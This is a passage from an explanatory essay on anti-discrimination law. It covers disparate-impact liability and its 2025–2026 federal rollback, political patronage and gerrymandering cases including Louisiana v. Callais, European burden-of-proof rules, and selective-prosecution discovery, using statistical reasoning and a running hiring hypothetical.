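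On the other reading, impact liability is a way to expose intent that plaintiffs can't prove directly. Scalia suggested in *Ricci* that it might survive as an "evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" deliberate discrimination. The *Inclusive Communities* majority wrote that it can counteract disguised animus, though they also mentioned unconscious prejudice.

The search for an alternative practice best supports this second reading. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court reasoned that if another test would serve the employer as well without a similar racial effect, the employer may be using its own test as a pretext. Suppose 1,000 employers use tests that screen out women, and the 100 who want that result all refuse to switch to an alternative. If the alternative is just as good and costs no more, perhaps only a tenth of the other 900 will refuse, out of inertia. That makes 100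 guilty refusals and 90 innocent ones, so an employer who refuses is about 53 percent likely to have bad intent. If the alternative costs more and 80 percent of the innocent employers refuse it, there are 720 innocent refusals, and the likelihood falls to about 12 percent.

If the man and the woman in a close call really are equally good, tossing a coin would be an unusually easy alternative to the manager's judgment. The delivery company's drivers would be just as good on average, and men would get about 150 of the 300 jobs instead of 240. The company can't easily claim both that the candidates were tied and that the manager's choices improved the result. It might answer that he noticed small differences that weren't recorded in the file, but then it should have to show that what he noticed predicts good driving.

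The evidentiary reading, however, is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* or the statute. If impact matters only as evidence of intent, the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent should have ended the case. Under the statute, an employer that can't justify its practice loses, and the plaintiff needs to offer an alternative only if the employer does justify it. Congress seems to have made unjustified harm unlawful regardless of the employer's intent, even though the same facts often reveal a good deal about that intent.

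### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give impact enforcement low priority and to start repealing regulations based on the theory. A Justice Department press release (2026) quotes the order's exaggerated claim that impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. New Haven's exams had ratios as low as 0.34, and the *Ricci* majority still thought the city could have defended them.

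In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programs. Title VI itself, unlike Title VII, has no disparate-impact provision. Only the government had been able to enforce the disparate-impact regulations since 2001, when the Supreme Court held that private parties can't sue under them.

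Employment law was harder to change because Congress had put disparate-impact liability in the statute. The EEOC's chair asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the provisions were constitutional. The Office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, concludes that they are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Office's lawyers relied partly on *Callais*, the 2026 voting-rights decision, and adopted the evidentiary reading. They would allow liability only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and they set three limits.

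An employer would have to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. They would also have to prove that an available alternative is equally effective and causes less disparity. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

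The list of presumptively valid requirements includes the two that the Court struck down in *Griggs*, diplomas and test scores. Duke Power could have plausibly argued that both improve a workforce. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the segregated jobs and the timing of the tests. Duke Power may well have discriminated intentionally in Draper, but the Court didn't decide the case on that ground.

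The Office also found the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should validate it, meaning show with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Office counted between 19 and 34 "essential" requirements for the documentation alone, depending on the type of study. The Office's complaint about complexity is fair, especially for small employers, but it is a reason to simplify the guidelines and doesn't show that validation is unconstitutional.

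The EEOC has been rolling back its own rules. In July, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026). Later that month, it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In October, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

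The Uniform Guidelines have taken longer to rescind. The federal government's personnel office dropped them from its own hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). In June, the White House approved the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements through June 2029, DirectEmployers (2026) notes. Calculating a selection rate requires these records because they show who applied.

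### What remains law

None of this changes Title VII. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can make binding rules under that statute only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so its guidelines never bound the courts. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims after filing a charge with the agency. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question is the same for a diploma requirement and for a machine that scores résumés: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

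States can also enforce their own laws. California and New Jersey, among others, recognize impact claims in employment. But the Constitution binds states too, so a court that accepted the Office's constitutional argument might have to narrow these laws. The 2025 executive order told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge them.

The retreat will probably matter most in cases about discretion. If the EEOC stops bringing impact cases, there will be no plaintiff as well placed to challenge a large company's use of discretion, because private plaintiffs, unlike the agency, have to overcome *Wal-Mart*.

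Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the Office in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality. They also argue that the Office gives no evidence that the disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the Office ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions upholding the doctrine. They point out that the Office's opinions have no special weight outside the executive branch.

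Kim and Johnson are right that the statute doesn't require proportional hiring, since an employer can keep a valid test even if its results are very uneven. Their point about evidence is weaker. The Office relies mainly on *Ricci*, a case about only one city, but hidden quotas would leave little evidence to find. The disagreement is partly over what to do when evidence is so limited. Kim and Johnson would keep a rule Congress enacted until someone shows that it causes discrimination, while the Office thinks the incentive to use quotas is reason enough to narrow it.

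The Office's position is weakest on the statute's text. Congress stated in 1991 that it meant to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even under *Wards Cove*, the test was whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", which requires more than being rational or convenient. The Office also treats proof of an equally effective alternative as essential to any liability, although the statute requires that proof only after the employer has justified its practice. Morenoff (2026), who directs the American Civil Rights Project and opposes impact liability, calls the Office's constitutional analysis "admirable" but argues that it does not reconcile the text with any continued impact liability.

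If the statute can't be read in the narrower way, courts will have to decide whether its impact provisions are constitutional as written. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that welcomes the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue a company for making race-conscious decisions and the company will answer that it was trying to avoid an impact suit. A judge would then have to address the question that Scalia said the Court had postponed.

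## Does the law forbid favoring a political faction?

Suppose the delivery manager's 300 close calls are between supporters of two political parties, and one party's supporters get 240 of the jobs. Luck is as unlikely to explain this as it was when the manager chose between men and women. But in many states the rejected applicants would have no claim, because Title VII doesn't cover political affiliation.

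Some legislatures have passed laws against political discrimination. The District of Columbia forbids private employers to discriminate by political affiliation, Seattle protects political ideology, and California bars employers from trying to control their workers' politics. The European Convention on Human Rights requires its member states to secure the rights it lists without discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion". The Convention binds only governments, but they may have to protect people from companies. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), a private firm had dismissed a driver after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party, and British law gave workers with less than a year's service no way to challenge such a dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights held, four to three, that Britain had violated his freedom of association.

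Where no such law applies, private individuals and organizations may usually favor whom they like. The First Amendment restrains only governments, and it often protects private favoritism. A newspaper may endorse the same party at every election. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. A private individual or organization can still agree by contract to be neutral, as some companies do when they sell AI models to federal agencies under rules on ideological neutrality.

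### Public jobs

Governments have much less freedom as employers. For most of American history, the party that won an election could give public jobs to its supporters, a practice known as patronage. When Richard Elrod, a Democrat, became sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, in 1970, his office dismissed Republican employees, including a process server and a guard at the juvenile court. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment forbids such dismissals, because people who need their jobs will hide or change their beliefs to keep them. The justices made an exception for policymaking jobs, because voters expect a new government to carry out new policies.

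*Branti v. Finkel* (1980) replaced that exception with a more precise test. A government that wants to consider an employee's party must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. The coach of a state university's football team makes policy, but his party has nothing to do with his work. A governor may insist that his speechwriters share his politics. Some states have election judges from both parties at each polling place, so party is a proper qualification for that job even though the judges make no policy.

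The Court extended the rule to hiring, promotions and transfers in *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990). Governor James Thompson had frozen hiring for about 60,000 state jobs and allowed exceptions one at a time. The employees who sued said his office checked whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries or worked for the party. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that patronage was too old and open a tradition to be unconstitutional, and that it holds parties together. His second argument is reasonable for people who run campaigns but weaker for Cynthia Rutan, a rehabilitation counselor who said the state had repeatedly denied her promotion because she had not supported the Republicans.

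The rules of proof come from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, called a radio station about his principal's memo on teachers' dress. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing the call and obscene gestures he had made at students. The board might have dropped him over the gestures alone, and the justices didn't want the call to leave him better off than if he had kept quiet. They therefore held that once an employee proves that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in a decision, the employer has to prove that it would have made the same decision without that conduct. The Court later used this rule in *Price Waterhouse*.

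This rule helps employees more than *Burdine*, which only requires the employer to offer evidence of a lawful reason. The difference matters most in close calls. A county official who chose a party member over an equally good applicant can easily find a respectable reason, but will struggle to prove that it would have led to the same choice if politics had played no part.

### A new mayor clears out city hall

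Elections often lead to mass dismissals, and patterns in those dismissals can help either the employees or the employer in court. In November 1984, José Aponte of the Popular Democratic Party defeated the New Progressive Party incumbent to become mayor of Carolina, Puerto Rico. During his first year he dismissed or declined to renew several hundred city employees, and 357 of them sued (*Acevedo-Diaz v. Aponte*, 1st Cir. 1993).

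The defense relied on statistics to show that the city couldn't afford its staff. The payroll took up 80 percent of the budget, and the previous mayor had made between 250 and 300 appointments in the four months before the election. The workforce eventually fell from 2,869 to 1,966. After a four-month trial, the jury rejected 240 of the 255 claims it considered.

The number of dismissed opponents would have proved little here by itself. If four in five of the old mayor's recent hires supported his party, and his successor dismissed recent hires at random, about four in five of those dismissed would still be supporters of that party. The plaintiffs needed to show that the cuts fell more heavily on their party than politically neutral cuts would have.

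The trial judge thought the budget crisis was an overwhelming defense and set aside the fifteen verdicts for employees. Eleven employees appealed, and the First Circuit reinstated nine of their verdicts. The court reasoned that overall figures on staff cuts "may mask individual dismissals which were purely discriminatory". The employer in Carolina therefore couldn't use a general need for cuts to prove that each dismissal was innocent, the reverse of the problem in *McCleskey*, where a general pattern wasn't enough to prove bias in the defendant's own case.

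The two who lost had little evidence beyond their party and the timing of their dismissals. One was a messenger who lost her job when the city cut its messengers from 42 to 10, partly by seniority. She conceded that she had too little seniority to stay. The judges feared that new officials would avoid necessary budget cuts if every dismissed opponent could get a jury trial on such evidence.

The nine who won had evidence about the reasons for their own dismissals. The city told a guard by letter that his appointment had lapsed, withdrew the letter, and five months later dismissed him for lacking the minimum qualifications, although there was no evidence that he lacked them. It dismissed a computer operator on the ground that he had been a year short of the required experience when it hired him in 1978, even though he had seven years of it by 1985.

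A plaintiff in a political case also has to show that the employer knew her politics, which usually aren't visible the way sex or race is. Most of the eleven had made their politics obvious. Several had belonged to the old mayor's "advance team", which wore uniforms and arranged his campaign appearances. The faction doesn't have to be a whole party. The First Circuit (2000) treated discrimination within a single party as a First Amendment matter too.

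### The Honors Program

Applicants for entry-level jobs are harder to protect, because employers reject most of them anyway and rarely explain why. The Justice Department's Honors Program hires new lawyers for career posts, and civil service law forbids the department to consider political affiliation when filling them. From 2002 to 2006, a committee made up mostly of political appointees could reject candidates the department's divisions wanted to interview, and it gave the divisions no reasons.

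After an anonymous letter to Congress, internal investigators read the applications and classified them by the politicians and groups the candidates listed. *An Investigation of Allegations of Politicized Hiring in the Department of Justice* (2008), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports how many candidates the committee rejected.

| Affiliation on the application | 2002, all candidates | 2002, highly qualified | 2006, all candidates | 2006, highly qualified |
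|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 80 of 100 (80%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 83 of 150 (55%) | 35 of 87 (40%) |
| Conservative | 4 of 46 (9%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Neither | 223 of 765 (29%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 98 of 424 (23%) | 35 of 275 (13%) |
| Democratic | 43 of 61 (70%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 22 of 46 (48%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Republican | 5 of 46 (11%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
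| No party | 259 of 804 (32%) | 20 of 57 (35%) | 158 of 534 (30%) | 59 of 335 (18%) |

In 2002 the committee had to cut about a third of the candidates because the budget covered only about 600 interviews. If it had cut everyone at the same rate, it would have cut about 34 of the 100 liberals. It cut 80, which is almost ten standard deviations more.

To test whether the liberals had worse records, the investigators repeated the comparison among candidates who met high academic standards. They took these standards from the screeners themselves, so the committee could hardly complain that they had valued the wrong qualities. For 2002 they counted only people who had attended a top-20 law school, ranked in the top fifth of their class, served on the law review and won a federal clerkship. For 2006 they used the looser standards of Daniel Fridman, a screener who said he approved almost anyone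 with good grades from a good school.

The groups of highly qualified candidates were much smaller. Among those from 2002, the excess of rejected liberals is still about four standard deviations, but the excess of rejected Democrats is little more than one. The strongest evidence was therefore about ideology, which the law doesn't mention, rather than political affiliation, which it does. The Inspector General answered that screeners can use ideology as a proxy for party. That is plausible, since few applicants had worked for a politician, while many had joined a group with a recognizable outlook.

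The investigators reached different conclusions about the two years. The 2002 committee's members had kept no record of their reasons, remembered little and denied considering politics. The investigators concluded from the data that the committee had considered affiliations, but they couldn't prove that any particular member had. As in *Teamsters*, the pattern was enough for a finding against the institution but didn't show which individuals were responsible.

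The investigators had better evidence for 2006. Esther Slater McDonald, a screener, wrote in an email that she had voted against candidates for "leftist commentary and buzz words" such as "social justice". Michael Elston, who led the committee, told colleagues that the main problem was poor grades. But when the investigators showed him about 50 strong applications that the committee had struck, he often couldn't explain the decision. He said he might have refused to reinstate one candidate because a division had listed him fourth of six, yet he had reinstated the fifth, who had lower grades from a lower-ranked school and no political affiliations. He faulted another candidate, who had worked on John Kerry's presidential campaign, partly for using too many exclamation points, though the investigators counted three in three pages.

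Lawyers in the divisions had found similar pairs among applicants for summer internships. The committee rejected a student in the top 5 percent of his class at Cleveland State who had worked for a Democratic congressman, but approved one from the same school who was in the top 20 percent and listed no particular political experience.

The investigators found that McDonald and Elston had broken civil service law. Both had already resigned, so the department couldn't discipline them.

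### Chicago's interview scores

The Honors Program investigators could trust applicants' grades because law schools had awarded them, but in Chicago, city officials faked the qualifications. Court orders known as the *Shakman* decrees, named after a lawyer who had challenged the city's patronage, barred the city from considering politics when filling most jobs. Robert Sorich, an official in the mayor's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, and his colleagues nevertheless decided in advance which applicants would be hired, many of whom were campaign workers for politicians allied with the mayor. They sent the names to city departments, where staff held sham interviews and gave the chosen applicants the highest scores.

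Anyone who checked the files would have found that the applicants with the highest scores got the jobs. A regression that included the interview scores would have shown no effect of politics, just as it would show no effect of sex if the delivery manager marked women down for reliability before hiring by score. Detecting the scheme required evidence from outside the scores, such as lists of winners drawn up before the interviews and testimony from people who had filled in the forms.

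In *United States v. Sorich* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Sorich and three others on charges that included mail fraud. The defendants argued that they had taken no bribes, but the judges thought it enough that the scheme had given jobs to people who hadn't earned them. Two years later, the Supreme Court limited "honest services" fraud, one of the prosecution's theories, to bribes and kickbacks, so a similar prosecution would be harder now. The deception in Chicago mattered because the city had a duty to ignore politics. A private company that held the same sham interviews might have treated its applicants unfairly without breaking any law on political discrimination.

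### Drawing maps for a party

Legislatures that draw electoral districts may favor a party openly. In 2016, North Carolina's Republican legislators drew a congressional map for a state whose voters were almost evenly divided. David Lewis, who helped lead the work, said he wanted the map to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats because he didn't think eleven and two was possible. Republicans won ten seats that year with about 53 percent of the vote.

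The plaintiffs could also measure the bias. An expert had a computer draw 3,000 maps using the state's other criteria but not its partisan aim, and every one would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the state's map. The plaintiffs therefore had an admission of intent and a baseline for measuring its effect, which is stronger evidence than almost any plaintiff in an employment case has.

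The challengers lost five to four in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to help a party. He didn't defend the practice, but legislatures may take some account of politics, and he found no legal standard for deciding how much is too much. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the computer-drawn maps answered his objection, because a judge could use them to compare the state's map against the state's own criteria and wouldn't have to invent a fair share of seats. She was right that the maps provide a baseline, but they don't settle how far from it a legislature may go. Courts have drawn such lines in jury and employment cases, however.

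After *Rucho*, partisanship became useful as a defense. The Constitution still forbids states to sort voters mainly by race without a compelling reason. But where most Black voters are Democrats, a map that hurts Democrats will also hurt Black voters, and a state can say it considered only party. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), South Carolina said it had moved voters around Charleston to make a district safer for Republicans. The Supreme Court accepted this explanation, six to three. The majority presumed that the legislature had acted in good faith, and it faulted the challengers for not producing a map that would have served Republicans as well with a better racial balance.

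### *Louisiana v. Callais*

*Alexander* was a constitutional case, so the challengers had to prove a racial motive. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had not required such proof since 1982, when Congress amended it to cover any practice that "results in" a denial of the right to vote on account of race. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers had to show that a minority group could form the majority in a reasonably shaped district, that it voted together, and that white voters usually defeated its candidates. If they did, the court looked at all the circumstances, including the state's history.

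About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. In 2022 the legislature drew six congressional districts, one of them with a Black majority, and a federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, and a group of non-Black voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that Section 2 had never required the second district, so Louisiana had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it.

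Alito reached that result by reading Section 2 more narrowly. A state is now liable only if the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. A court need not find intent, so it doesn't have to work out what a whole legislature was thinking. Alito argued that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination, so Congress can't use its power to enforce the amendment to ban mere disparate impact. Six weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel drew on this reasoning in its opinion on Title VII.

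Writing for the majority, Alito defined the baseline for minority voters' opportunity as whatever results when the state applies its own lawful criteria. These can include equal populations, compact shapes, intact counties, safe seats for incumbents and an advantage for one party, and he described them as the settings of a computer program. If the program produces many maps with majority-Black districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive.

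Whether a state's map looks suspicious depends on which settings the program may lawfully use to draw maps for comparison. Suppose a program draws 1,000 maps of a six-district state using only population, shape and county lines, and 950 of them have a majority-Black district. The state's own map has none, which looks highly suspicious. The state then explains that it also wanted all six seats to be safe for Republicans. If nearly all Black voters are Democrats, a majority-Black district can't be a safe Republican one. So when the program adds the state's goal to its settings, none of the next 1,000 maps has a majority-Black district, and the state's map looks typical.

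The majority allows this kind of explanation. Challengers must offer a map drawn without using race that meets every lawful goal of the state, including political ones, at least as well as the state's map. They must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party affiliation doesn't explain. The Supreme Court found that the challengers to Louisiana's 2022 map had done neither. Their preferred map would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican member of Congress, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. Their voting analysis showed that Black and white voters supported different candidates, but it didn't control for party.

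Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, imagined a state with a round county in the middle that is 90 percent Black and votes Democratic, surrounded by districts that are 90 percent white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and attaches one to each of six white districts, so that Black voters can no longer elect anyone they choose. Under *Gingles* this was a clear violation. Now the state only has to say that it wanted six Republican seats, and no challenger can draw a map with both those seats and a majority-Black district. Kagan called this an "automatic political-gerrymandering defense". A state could also defend such a map by saying that it wanted to protect an incumbent or keep an old district's core intact.

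Alito replied that without the new requirements, litigants could get around *Rucho* by presenting a partisan complaint as a racial one. He also thought challengers could still win with the right evidence. In *Gingles*, white Democrats had refused to vote for Black Democrats, which party loyalty could not explain. And computers can now draw millions of maps, so if a map exists that meets the state's goals with a better racial balance, challengers should be able to find it.

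That last argument fails where it matters most. When race and party coincide almost completely, a legislature that wants to weaken Black voters and one that wants only Republican seats will draw the same map. No suitable alternative will exist in either case, so its absence doesn't help a court tell the two apart. The map doesn't prove a racial motive either, so the justices were disagreeing about who should lose when the evidence fits both explanations, much as in *Feeney*. Kagan's answer has more support in the statute, since Congress chose the words "results in" after the Court had demanded proof of purpose. Alito's depends on his view of how far Congress's power extends.

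The majority also improved the legal status of partisan advantage. In *Rucho*, the Court had said that federal courts can't police it, but in *Callais* the Court called it a "constitutionally permissible criterion" that challengers have to accommodate. Kagan objected that the Court was weakening the Voting Rights Act to "make the world safe for partisan gerrymanders" (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2026). By mid-May 2026, some legislatures had already redrawn their maps to eliminate majority-minority districts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

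### Finding the duty first

A lopsided total in favor of a faction can therefore be proof of a violation, legally irrelevant, or a winning defense. Before measuring a tilt, an investigator has to establish whether the decision-maker owed anyone a duty of neutrality, where that duty comes from, and what exceptions it has. This step can decide a case about political favoritism, while in race and sex cases it is usually short because the duty is so broad.

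Suppose 240 of the 300 jobs went to Republicans. If the employer is a county road department, the pattern is evidence of a First Amendment violation. If the jobs are writing speeches for a Republican governor, the governor can lawfully prefer Republicans, and we would expect them to get even more of the jobs. If the employer is a private delivery company in a state with no law against political discrimination by private employers, the company may have favored Republicans deliberately without breaking the law.

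Whether an employer has this duty also determines how admitting political bias affects its case. Suppose Black applicants sue the private company because it hired few of them, and the manager testifies that he never considered race and preferred Republicans. If the court believes him, the company defeats the disparate treatment claim, since Title VII doesn't forbid that motive. But he has also identified a practice that excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, and in a disparate impact case the company would have to show that preferring Republicans is necessary for the job of driving a van. A manager at the county road department who gave the same testimony would be admitting to the political favoritism that *Rutan* forbids.

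## Who must explain a pattern when the method is hidden?

A woman rejected by the delivery company may hear that nearly all its new drivers are men, but the company has the applications, the scores and the manager's notes. In several earlier cases, the challengers won because they could see the records. San Francisco admitted its permit figures, and Timothy Foster got the prosecutors' file, though only after almost twenty years. When challengers can't see the records, a court has to decide whether they should lose for lack of proof or the decision-maker should lose for failing to explain the pattern.

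American plaintiffs can usually make an employer hand over relevant records through a procedure called discovery. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the employer must also state a reason for its decision. Most courts in continental Europe have no procedure as broad as discovery, so European law has relied more on shifting the burden of proof.

### The pay supplements at Danfoss

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, added individual supplements to its workers' basic pay for "mobility", training and length of service. A woman who earned less than a man doing the same work couldn't find out why. A union brought a case for two women and showed that men in their pay grades earned more on average. Across 157 workers, the gap was 6.85 percent. The case is *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), known as *Danfoss*.

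The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, held that an employer whose pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" must prove that it doesn't discriminate, once a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees. The judges reasoned that a worker facing such a system can show only a difference in average pay, so requiring more proof from her would make her right to equal pay worthless.

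The woman doesn't have to adjust the average for lawful differences such as length of service, although an American plaintiff usually would. If the men earn more only because they have worked there longer, the employer can quickly show this from its payroll records, but she can't do the calculation herself.

The judges also considered which explanations would be good enough. Length of service needed no special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. An employer that rewarded training had to show that the training mattered for the employee's specific tasks. It had to show the same for "mobility" if that meant willingness to work varying hours in varying places, which family duties made harder for many women. But if "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, the employer could not justify a systematic disadvantage to women, because the judges found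 it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

That last point would decide the dispute over the delivery manager's reliability scores, because the court would blame the scoring if women scored lower on average. This assumes that men and women are equally reliable on average, which is sensible for men and women in general but less safe for a single company, which might have recruited its men and women in different ways.

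### From equal pay to a general rule

The European Union later extended the shift in the burden of proof to other kinds of discrimination. In 2000, the member states adopted the Race Equality Directive, which they had to write into their national laws. Under Article 8, if the person complaining establishes facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination has occurred, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. Other European equality directives use identical wording (Ringelheim 2019).

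Facts other than statistics can also raise the presumption of discrimination. In a 2008 case, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 8 to a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The court held that this statement was enough to raise the presumption, and that the company could rebut it by showing that its actual hiring was different.

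The second step places a much heavier burden on employers than *Burdine* does. If the judge thinks discrimination is exactly as likely as not at the end of the case, a European employer that has reached this step loses, while an American one would win. A defendant at this step therefore has to prove something close to innocence. A British minister told Parliament that defendants would not have "to prove their innocence" because the complainant must first prove facts that support an inference of discrimination (Hansard, 2001), but this is a fair description of only the first step.

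### When the employer refuses to answer

The first step is hard for someone who has no facts. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied for a job as a software developer at a German company, Speech Design. The company rejected her without interviewing her or giving a reason, advertised a similar job, and rejected her again. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired.

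In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice held that European law gave Meister, a rejected job applicant, no right to see the hiring file or even to learn whether the company had hired anyone. But a national court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider the company's complete refusal to provide information, and the fact that it hadn't interviewed her even though it didn't dispute her qualifications. The German court ruled against her the following year.

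In a case about an Irish university, the judges had already refused a general right of access to other candidates' applications. A man who thought he was better qualified than a successful female candidate had asked for the other applications, and the university gave him only redacted copies. The Handbook on European non-discrimination law's *Shifting the burden of proof* notes that such files contain other people's personal data. That is a good reason not to open them to everyone who suspects discrimination.

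Meister needed facts to shift the burden of proof to the employer, but those facts were in the employer's file. Veldman (2012) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Het kip-ei-probleem van prima facie bewijs bij discriminatie*.

An employer's refusal to disclose its method is strong evidence of bias only if innocent employers rarely refuse. The same is true of a refusal to adopt an equally good alternative test. Many innocent employers now refuse to disclose their methods out of habit or concern for privacy. A duty to disclose would make refusal stronger evidence because fewer innocent employers would refuse.

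The European Union has since created such a duty for pay. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/970* (2023), known as the Pay Transparency Directive, lets workers ask for the average pay, by sex, of people doing the same work or work of equal value. An employer that has not met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. The women at Danfoss first had to show a difference in average pay, but under this rule a breach of those duties is enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. Courts must also be able to order an employer to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

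Member states had until June 7, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026) shows that Greece and Spain had followed by November 20, for a total of six out of 27, although some of Lithuania's duties start only in January. Finland's parliament has passed a law that is not yet in force. Germany and Sweden have not introduced bills, and Sweden's government wants to reopen the directive. In Italy, employers face no fine for a breach of the transparency duties alone, so the shift in the burden of proof is one of the main reasons to comply.

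None of this would have helped Meister, because the directive gives job applicants information about pay but not about rival candidates.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from December 9, 2026, contains similar presumptions. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers software, but it concerns defects and damage such as injury or lost data, not bias. Someone denied a job because of a biased hiring program would have to rely on discrimination law.

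### Statistics for a single employee

British courts found a more direct solution in 1988. An employee named Singh claimed that a public transport authority in the English Midlands had refused him promotion because of his race. Brightmine's *Discrimination* reports that an industrial tribunal ordered the authority to disclose the ethnic origin of past successful and unsuccessful candidates for promotion. The authority lost its appeal against the order.

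In *West Midlands Passenger Transport Executive v Singh*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that statistics may reveal a pattern in how an employer treats a group, from which a tribunal may infer discrimination. The judges had in mind "a conscious or unconscious racial attitude", so the inference could cover managers unaware of their own bias. According to isurv, a professional information service, the records had to be relevant and necessary for a fair decision, and producing them must not be oppressive for either side.

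Singh did not have to prove a pattern before he saw the figures that might reveal one. The order to disclose them did not determine whether the authority had discriminated. Disclosure would have taken some clerical time, but if the figures had shown nothing unusual, the authority would have had a good defense. The weakness of this approach is that an employer that never records its applicants' ethnic origin has no figures to disclose.

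### Twenty-four crack cases

American defendants who accuse prosecutors of bias face a much higher barrier. In 1992, federal prosecutors in the Los Angeles area charged Armstrong and several others, all Black, with selling crack cocaine and with firearms offenses. Their lawyers suspected that white dealers were going to state court, where sentences were much shorter. One defendant faced a possible mandatory life sentence in federal court but could have served as little as six years under California law.

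The defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to list similar cases from the previous three years, give the defendants' race and explain how they chose whom to charge. The prosecutors refused, and the judge dismissed the case so that they could appeal.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the prosecutors by eight votes to one. To see prosecutors' files, a defendant must make a "credible showing" that they could have charged similar people of another race and did not. The majority reasoned that prosecution belongs to the executive branch, that courts presume prosecutors do their duty properly, and that searching the files takes prosecutors away from other work and may reveal their strategy. It also thought that because a claim of selective prosecution is hard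 to prove, evidence for it should be hard to obtain.

The Supreme Court majority in United States v. Armstrong was right that 24 Black defendants in 24 crack cases means little without a baseline. If 90 percent of crack dealers in the area were Black, an unbiased prosecutor would produce 24 Black defendants in a row about 8 percent of the time. If half were Black, the chance would be about 1 in 17 million. The majority pointed out that more than 90 percent of people sentenced for federal crack trafficking in 1994 were Black.

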